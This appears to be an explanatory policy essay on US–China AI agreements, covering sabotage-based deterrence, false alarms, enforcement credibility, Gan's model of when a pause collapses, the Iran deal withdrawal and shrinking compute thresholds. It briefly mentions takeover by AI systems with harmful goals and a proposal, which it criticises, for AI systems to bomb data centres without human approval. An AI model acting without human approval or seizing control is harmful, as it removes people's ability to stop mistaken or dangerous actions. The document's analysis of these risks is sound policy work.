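Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. It was described in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. In their account, if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and with strikes on data centres if those failed. This threat should deter states from trying. The three argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, and that it could be stable if governments worked to maintain it.

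This approach avoids the hardest step in Plan A, which is getting two rivals to sign and keep a very demanding agreement. It also needs no host countries. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think threats alone are not enough. They also want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make the work inside those centres more transparent. Greater transparency would raise the same fear of espionage that makes inspections difficult.

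The AI Futures Project also considered sabotage, in an alternative called Plan B. In this scenario, the United States attacks China's AI programme to gain time for safety work. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. Plan B is a one-sided campaign, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will make attacks unnecessary. Even so, the scenario illustrates how hard it may be to stop at cyberattacks once they begin.

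### What a false alarm would do

Both proposals assume that a state can recognise a dangerous project in time, but a faulty recorder could make ordinary work at an American data centre look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

Under Plan A, Chinese officials could check the alarm against the published research logs, call their American counterparts and send in engineers. If they were still worried, they could withhold the codes that keep the chips running. If the alarm proved false, only a few days' work might be lost, provided that withholding the codes switched the chips off without damaging them. But the United States would probably withhold its own codes in return. If either country moved to seize a site and the staff destroyed the chips, the chips would be lost even if the alarm proved false.

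Without an agreement, China would have to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It might start with a small cyberattack to slow down the American project. The Americans, knowing they had done nothing unusual, would see the attack as the start of a larger campaign. They might also mistake a hardware fault for an attack, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and engineers who expected sabotage might blame a rival.

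How often a state should act on doubtful evidence depends on what acting costs. If a response would reliably stop a real breakout, it is worthwhile when:

chance that the alarm is genuine > cost of responding ÷ loss from the breakout

Suppose that a state would lose 500 from a rival's breakout. A cyberattack that meant a loss of 10 would be worth launching once the chance of a breakout reached 2 per cent. Destroying both countries' new data centres, at a loss of 100, would be worthwhile at 20 per cent. If the economy came to depend on those data centres and the loss rose to 300, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. In the earlier example, an alarm from a single check at a site had a 32 per cent chance of being genuine. Such an alarm would probably be false, but it would still justify the cyberattack, and it would justify destroying the data centres if the loss from doing so were 100.

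These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real dilemma. If a state loses little by responding, its threat to respond is credible, but it is likely to hit innocent projects. A larger loss protects those projects but may let a cheat escape. Kokotajlo accepts this tradeoff and wants the loss to be large, so that governments do not destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

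Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that a state would lose too much by enforcing it. A state that destroyed the cheat's data centres would lose its own, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attack could also deter enforcement. The plan also puts chip factories and robots within the rival's reach, because a cheat that kept them could rebuild quickly. Carrying out the threat would therefore destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson points to Nvidia's lobbying against export controls on its chips and expects companies to lobby much harder in this case.

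China would have a further reason not to punish an American violation, because doing so could leave it further behind. According to Forethought, in the scenario the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each also stores older chips that the other cannot reach, in the same proportions as the world's compute before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China had 8 per cent. If both countries lost their new data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

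On the same figures, the United States has the opposite incentive. A president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China might treat weak evidence as a reason to destroy both countries' new compute. Any state that expected this, or feared that its rival had already started a secret intelligence explosion, would be tempted to strike first. The enormous economic loss should discourage such a strike, as Kokotajlo intends, but the data centres' vulnerability would make every crisis more dangerous.

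Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not carry out the threat. He describes a case in which a new American president favours AI and companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are unconvinced but think things will probably be fine, so they let the United States go ahead. Officials who had spent years on the agreement might explain away earlier warnings for similar reasons. He argues that even then, the world would have had several more years to study the risks than in an open race. That is true, but the race could also run many times faster by then.

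Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. Automating the strikes would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop a strike that began with a false alarm. Automation would also contradict the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

His other suggestion is better. The two countries could ban new data centres and chip factories but allow cautious progress in software, so that neither would have years of accumulated computing power to use if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative, and it would give governments more time to respond. Its main drawback is that advances in algorithms can't be reversed. Better software would also leak to covert projects, leaks that the original plan tries to prevent.

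### Who decides, and where

Even a government willing to act would first need someone to judge whether missing chips are an accounting error or part of a covert project. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this makes the plan more dependent on trust than its supporters believe. The two countries would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the standards of evidence and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show a breach but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and the balance of power change.

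Kokotajlo replies that public research would let everyone check the evidence. A company accused of dangerous work would defend itself, and its competitors would have strong reason to argue the opposite, much as lawyers do in court. He also expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. This should lead to better-informed decisions, but the plan has no equivalent of a judge to settle disputes. Kokotajlo says he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The plan would be stronger if the two countries agreed beforehand which findings allowed them to withhold codes, for how long, and who had to confirm the findings first.

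Host countries might object to the data centres. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, said that if she were Canadian she might protest against a huge Chinese building project that foreign powers could one day fight over. Kokotajlo replied that other countries could volunteer, and that a host such as Mongolia might get money, access to information about the data centres or even a share in them. A host would also gain the power to seize the chips itself, which makes the offer more attractive but means that a change of government in Mongolia could upset the balance between the US and China.

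More AI powers would complicate enforcement further. Davidson expects that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's compute without Chinese help, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

### The authors' odds

The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Hamamoto gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent, from a supplement in which five of the six authors compare the options. All five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course, and they put its chance at 25 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese developers copy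 so much from American ones that slowing the United States would slow China too.

Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, estimates that an attempt at Plan A would have a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI systems with harmful goals, compared with 50 per cent for sabotaging China and 25 per cent for racing. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and they come from people who recommend the plan.

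The team member who commented on covert projects saw about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040, but only about a 10 per cent chance that covert projects would reach the level of top human experts undetected before then.

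## How long could an AI agreement hold, and what would end it?

The response window may shrink during an agreement even if both countries comply. Suppose the United States and China stopped developing more capable AI but kept building data centres. A country that broke the pause in its second year would have more chips than one that broke it in the first month, so it would need less time to overtake the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate when a pause would stop being worthwhile, which is after 18.9 months in the main example. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the inputs for illustration, so the number is not a forecast.

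### Four outcomes

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each can keep the pause or secretly go on developing its AI. The four possible outcomes have the same values for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other side does not answer | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

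These values combine the risk of an AI catastrophe, each country's share of power afterwards and the cost of development. If both countries pause, Gan assumes a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that survives gets 1 for survival and 2 for half of the strategic control that AI offers. Subtracting a development cost of 0.2 gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, the risk is 40 per cent and the cost is 0.8, which gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

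Without monitoring, both countries would race. If the other side pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other side advances, a country gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, so each country ends up with 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

### The least and the most monitoring

If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay when:

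3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5

This means *q* must be at least 32 per cent. The threshold is this low because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 more than it would by cooperating, while an unsuccessful one loses 1.5.

The chance of discovery depends on how intensive the monitoring is and how long inspectors have. Gan measures intensity by *m*, the average rate per month at which monitoring would reveal a secret advance. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and reaching 32 per cent requires:

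*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to detect a breakout, so most breakouts would go unnoticed until it was too late. A six-month window would require twice as much monitoring.

There is also a limit to what each country will pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so a country that had to spend more than 1.5 on monitoring would rather race. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, which means:

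*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556

As with Coe and Vaynman's conditions for inspection, an agreement is possible only if the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed the maximum at which the agreement is still worthwhile. The two limits are equal when 0.383 / *w* = 0.0556, which gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If a country has less time than that to respond to a breakout, the two sides will not accept enough monitoring to deter one.

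Even above 6.89 months, cooperation is possible rather than certain. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

Monitoring that deters a breakout would also often fail to stop one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time. The agreement therefore depends on each government correctly judging how much the other wants to win. If an unanswered breakout were worth 4.0 to the follower instead of 3.2, with nothing else changed, the critical window would rise to about 12.5 months. The follower needs only 12 months to catch up, so no agreement could begin.

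### Why the window shrinks

In the model, a follower six months behind a stationary leader takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because its progress slows as the gap closes. At first, 81 per cent of that progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own slower research. The 81 per cent figure is calculated, not measured, from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

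Compute doubles every six months in the model. Four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, so a secret project's own research could go twice as fast after a year of the pause. Both countries' best models stay exactly as they were, but the leader has less and less time to respond:

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
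|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it could get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating after two years, but neither government would want the amount of monitoring required.

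Inspections that were adequate when the two countries signed could therefore become inadequate even if nobody changed them. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breakout would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year into it they would be more than a month too late.

### What would move the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
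| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

Safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement required the follower to learn as fast as the leader, and inspectors checked that it did, the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation would fall from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation would be worth 2.6, and breakout would be less tempting. The agreement would last longer than in the main example if checking the safety research added less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

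With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement in the model holds until the model stops at month 31.8. The pause is due to end at month 36, too soon for a breakout begun after month 31.8 to succeed. Plan A's pause would last five years, so it would probably need several of these improvements at once.

How long an agreement could last depends heavily on how similar the two countries are. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, although an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much. If the two were also equal in capability, the outcome would depend on how long a lead had to be to be decisive. No agreement would work if six months were enough, but one could last until month 12.4 if it took 12 months.

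This is a problem for using the main example to represent China, because the example assumes a very weak follower. The follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. If the follower did more of its own research, so that 61 per cent of its initial progress came from the leader instead of 81 per cent, the date would move from month 18.9 to month 8.

### How much weight the date can bear

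Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the date when an agreement would end is very sensitive to the assumed risks. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75 per cent. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first rather let its rival win than join a race, so its threat to restart development would not be credible and monitoring could not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 25 per cent, racing would be less frightening and the agreement would last until month 0.1, or about three days.

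In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind but still be first to build AI that surpasses top experts in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have far less reason to break out. The main example therefore applies best to a world where even a temporary lead is dangerous, perhaps because a country could use it for cyberattacks.

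As long as compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up faster the later it starts. This trend is more reliable than the date. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep the catch-up time at 12 months. This supports Davidson's proposed ban on new data centres and chip factories, although the software progress he would allow could still shorten the catch-up time.

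### False alarms and lost secrets

Every finding in the model is true, and both countries see it. Real inspectors would sometimes accuse an honest state. A sketch that is not part of Gan's paper gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that false alarms arrive at a rate of 1 per cent a month, and that each one ends the agreement and starts a race. The chance of getting through two years without one is 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, so cooperation is worth:

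1.0 + 1.5 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 2.18

That is 2.18 instead of 2.5, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. The gain over racing falls from 1.5 to 1.18, so each country would give up about a fifth less to keep the agreement. This alone would lengthen the critical window to 8.8 months and move the last worthwhile date earlier, to about month 11. Breakout would also become more tempting, because an honest country could no longer count on the full rewards.

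A rate of 1 per cent a month may be optimistic. In the earlier example, 500 honest sites produced about five false alarms a year. If each one ended the agreement, cooperation would be worth hardly more than a race. Two years of cooperation would be worth about 1.90 if investigators cleared up 95 per cent of the false alarms, and 2.36 if they cleared up 99 per cent. A good procedure for settling anomalies could therefore help an agreement as much as better sensors would.

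In the model, the only drawback of more monitoring is its cost, but in practice it would usually bring more false alarms too.

The assumed cost of monitoring covers resources such as staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In the main example, an agreement could not begin if monitoring cost about 74 per cent more. A government would therefore refuse if it valued its lost secrets as highly as everything else it spent on inspection, because including them would double the cost.

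Other omissions might make the model too pessimistic. It represents one round of decisions at a time, but governments that expected to renew an agreement for many years would have more to lose by breaking it.

### Iran: an exit while inspectors reported compliance

In Gan's model, an agreement ends because deterring cheating becomes too expensive. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal for other reasons. Iran, the European Union and six powers, including the United States and China, completed that deal in July 2015. It restricted Iran's uranium enrichment and let international inspectors check that Iran was complying, according to the American Society of International Law.

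In March 2018 Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, told its board that Iran was carrying out its commitments. IAEA inspectors had been able to visit every site they needed to. On 8 May President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear deal and bring back sanctions. He called it "totally unacceptable" that limits on enrichment would lapse within 10 to 15 years. He did not accuse Iran of breaking the deal's terms, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). Later that month inspectors again found Iran in compliance, although they thought it could allow snap inspections more quickly, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA* (2018).

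Trump's speech, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, made an argument much like Gan's clock argument. He said that "even if Iran fully complies", it could soon be on the verge of a nuclear breakout. The White House added that the deal had enriched Iran's government and at best delayed its pursuit of nuclear weapons. These objections were about what the deal allowed, so more inspections could not have answered them.

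Most of the Iran deal's limits still had years to run when the United States withdrew, although the worry about their expiry was reasonable. Leaving early gave up that time and weakened Iran's reasons for restraint. According to the IAEA, Iran ordered a stop to some of its measures under the deal in May 2019, a year after the United States announced its withdrawal.

There was plenty of warning before the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Trump was keeping a campaign promise, against the advice of American allies, as Finnegan reported in *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal* (2018). In October 2017 he had refused to give Congress the certification that American law required, and in January 2018 he had threatened to leave. None of these signs came from Iran's nuclear plants, so anyone trying to predict the end of an AI agreement should watch elections and legislatures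 as well as data centres.

### New leaders and shifting power

An agreement that depends on a particular president or general secretary may not outlast that leader. Friedman would therefore begin with narrow obligations and concessions that either side could reverse, supported by national laws designed to survive a change of leader. American law could make it harder for a president to withdraw, but China's courts and legislature would be much less able to restrain the Communist Party.

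A long notice period might also help protect an agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make a country wait 12 months before leaving and hand over or disable its large clusters of chips during that time. If the country tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other members could still use force against it. But a government that wanted to leave in order to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences.

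The terms may also stop suiting one side. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Even if negotiators found terms acceptable to both, a new chip factory or a slowing economy could later make those terms unacceptable to one side.

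In the main example of Gan's model, each country expects to get half of the strategic control if they race. If the leader instead expected 55 per cent, cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. The follower would have less to gain from cooperation and more to gain from a successful breakout, so it would be harder to deter.

Governments may not agree on who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries could look at the same models and each conclude that the other was pulling ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

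Other countries also limit how long an agreement could hold. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore need almost every state to join. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), that could become harder as AI development spreads and more countries align with neither Washington nor Beijing. A war between the United States and China would be worse still, because it would prevent even basic diplomacy and give both countries a reason to build stronger AI. A war involving only one of the parties can be enough to stop inspections, as happened under New START.

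### When a small cluster is enough

A fixed limit on compute becomes less useful as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put this efficiency gain at two- to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

The differences between these estimates matter enormously. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. A site with 10,000 is about the smallest that satellites can usually find, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bring every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. The table shows how soon training would fit into clusters of each size, assuming that training takes the same time as before:

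| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 8.0 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 2.1 years |

Recent measurements are mostly near the slow end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of running open models at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 3.2 a year (plausible range 1.5 to 6.8). Progress might also slow under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured improvement came from developers' growing compute budgets rather than steady new ideas. If that is right, a ban on larger training runs would slow the gains, and a covert project with few chips would benefit less from them.

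But some gains come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery during an agreement could cut the number of chips needed from 100,000 to about 14,000 at once. Steady progress would at least give negotiators time to notice that their limit was becoming too high.

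The parties could respond by lowering the limit. Under the draft treaty, a technical body could lower it between formal reviews, but the United States or China could veto the change. The reviews would happen every three years, and in that time threefold annual progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 27. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well, although they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

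The worst case is a model that can do AI research by itself on a few chips. Once such a model existed, Barnett notes, no country could prove that it had deleted every copy, so an agreement would have to police small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise this point before passing it, and recommends acting early. By doing so, governments might restrict useful AI that would never have become dangerous.

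### Conditions for breakdown

| What could end the agreement | Early sign | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The response window becomes too short | Compute grows but detection deadlines stay the same | Tighten the deadlines over time, restart earlier or limit new chips |
| Monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth | A government cuts inspection budgets or complains about lost secrets | Cheaper instruments, managed access and matched safety research |
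| A false alarm starts a race | Inspectors find more anomalies than trials predicted | Agreed steps for investigation before either side takes precautions |
| Neither side believes the other would respond | Violations bring only protests | Responses agreed in advance, starting with small ones |
| A new leader rejects the agreement | A candidate campaigns against it, or a president refuses to certify it | National laws and long notice periods |
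| The balance of power shifts | One side says the limits lock it into second place | Regular reviews and concessions that either side can reverse |
| Small clusters become dangerous | Models trained just below the limit improve sharply | Lower limits and restrictions on research |
| A country outside the agreement catches up | Large numbers of chips accumulate there | Wider membership and export controls |
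| A crisis over something else stops inspections | Visas are delayed or meetings cancelled | Separate agreements for notifications, and exemptions from sanctions for inspectors |
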